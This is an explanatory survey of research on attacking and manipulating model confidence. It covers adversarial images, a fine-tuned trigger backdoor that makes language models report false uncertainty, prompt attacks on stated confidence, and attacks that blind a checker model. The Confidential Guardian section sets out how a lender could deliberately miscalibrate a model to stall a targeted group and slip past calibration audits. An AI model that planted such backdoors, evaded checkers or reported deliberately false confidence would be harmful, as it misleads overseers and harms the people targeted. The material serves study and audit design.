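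With full access to one ImageNet classifier, Galil and El-Yaniv made almost all of the most confident 20% of its answers wrong, although it was still right on 77.67% of photographs overall. The attack was weaker without access to the classifier's weights, but it still raised another network's error rate, averaged over all the fractions of cases it could choose to answer, from 7% to 46%. The same measure rose from 6% to 38% for an ensemble of five networks. The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a design trained to abstain. In one version, the error rate on the cases it chose to answer rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The attacker must know the right answers or have another accurate model to supply them.

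Later attacks targeted the confidence of language models. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in four language models by fine-tuning them on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. When the trigger was present, the models spread their probability almost evenly over the options while keeping the same top answer. The simplest trigger raised uncertainty on 97.2% to 100% of test questions, but these figures don't show by how much.

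*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks on the confidence that a model states in words. Changes to the prompt lowered average confidence by up to 30%, though the typical drop was much smaller, with two of the methods lowering it by about 6 and 8 points on average. Most of the defenses they tried didn't help or made things worse. The attacks often changed the answers too, so they isolated confidence less cleanly than the attacks on images did. The main tests used GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model, both now old.

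The strongest results are for models that answer questions about pictures. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures slightly while keeping the model's whole written answer identical. They tested seven measures of confidence on four models and three sets of questions, 84 combinations in all. When the attacker knew which answers were right, 83 of the 84 combinations ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Two of the measures also failed against an attacker who didn't know the right answers and just pushed high confidence down and low confidence up.

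Khanmohammadi and colleagues then simulated a system that accepts only confident answers. They set the confidence threshold so that 10% of wrong answers about unaltered pictures would be accepted. Under an attack aimed at this system, the answers it accepted were less accurate than the full set of answers in all 12 pairings of model and question set.

A separate model that checked the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to it. Its discrimination, measured by AUC, averaged 0.66 on unaltered pictures and 0.57 on pictures altered by an attacker without access. The average fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's scores and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access.

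These attacks require full access to the answering model and a separate calculation for each picture, and the altered pictures don't transfer well to other models. They therefore mainly threaten companies that build on openly available models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also did not attack methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy.

### False uncertainty as a pretext

A model's owner can manipulate the model's confidence without altering any inputs. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because rejecting them openly might attract a regulator's attention, the lender makes its model report low confidence about them, then sends them through a slow and demanding review until they give up. The lender's records show few rejections, and the extra reviews look like caution.

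To test whether this is possible, the researchers trained models normally on most cases but penalized high confidence on a chosen group. In the loan example, the model learned to give the right answer a probability of only about 60% for that group, so it remained the model's top answer but fell below a threshold of, say, 70%.

| Task | Group targeted | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
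|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| Does a person earn over $50,000? | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| How old is the person in a photograph? | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |

The loan model is still correct for 94% of the targeted applicants, but it reports about 60% confidence in those predictions. An audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong, but an audit of calibration can detect the gap between accuracy and confidence.

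The lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, so the researchers designed a check based on zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data.

1. The lender commits to its model cryptographically, so that it can't substitute another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
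3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that every reported probability came from the committed model.
4. The proof calculates the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, as for the ECE.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a published limit.

The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For the model that estimates ages, the researchers put it at 333 seconds per photograph, or nearly four days for 1,000.

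The mathematics prevents the lender from faking the calculation, but the check is reliable only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people and the lender uses the committed model on real applicants. Detection became less reliable as the researchers removed targeted people from the reference cases. Honest models can also be badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed check as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

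A small targeted group can also be hard to detect when it is mixed with people about whom the model is rightly uncertain. Suppose 50 targeted applicants share a bin with 450 others whose 60% confidence is accurate. Accuracy in the bin is then about 63%, so the lender would pass an audit that allows a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy. In the loan experiment the gap was 11 points, which is large enough to notice. Checking calibration separately for each group would reveal a smaller gap, but only if the auditor thought to check the targeted group.

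If a lender never recorded the information that distinguishes a group's good borrowers from its bad ones, its model's predictions would be genuinely uncertain for everyone in the group. The lender could then send the whole group to the slow review and pass even a group-by-group check.
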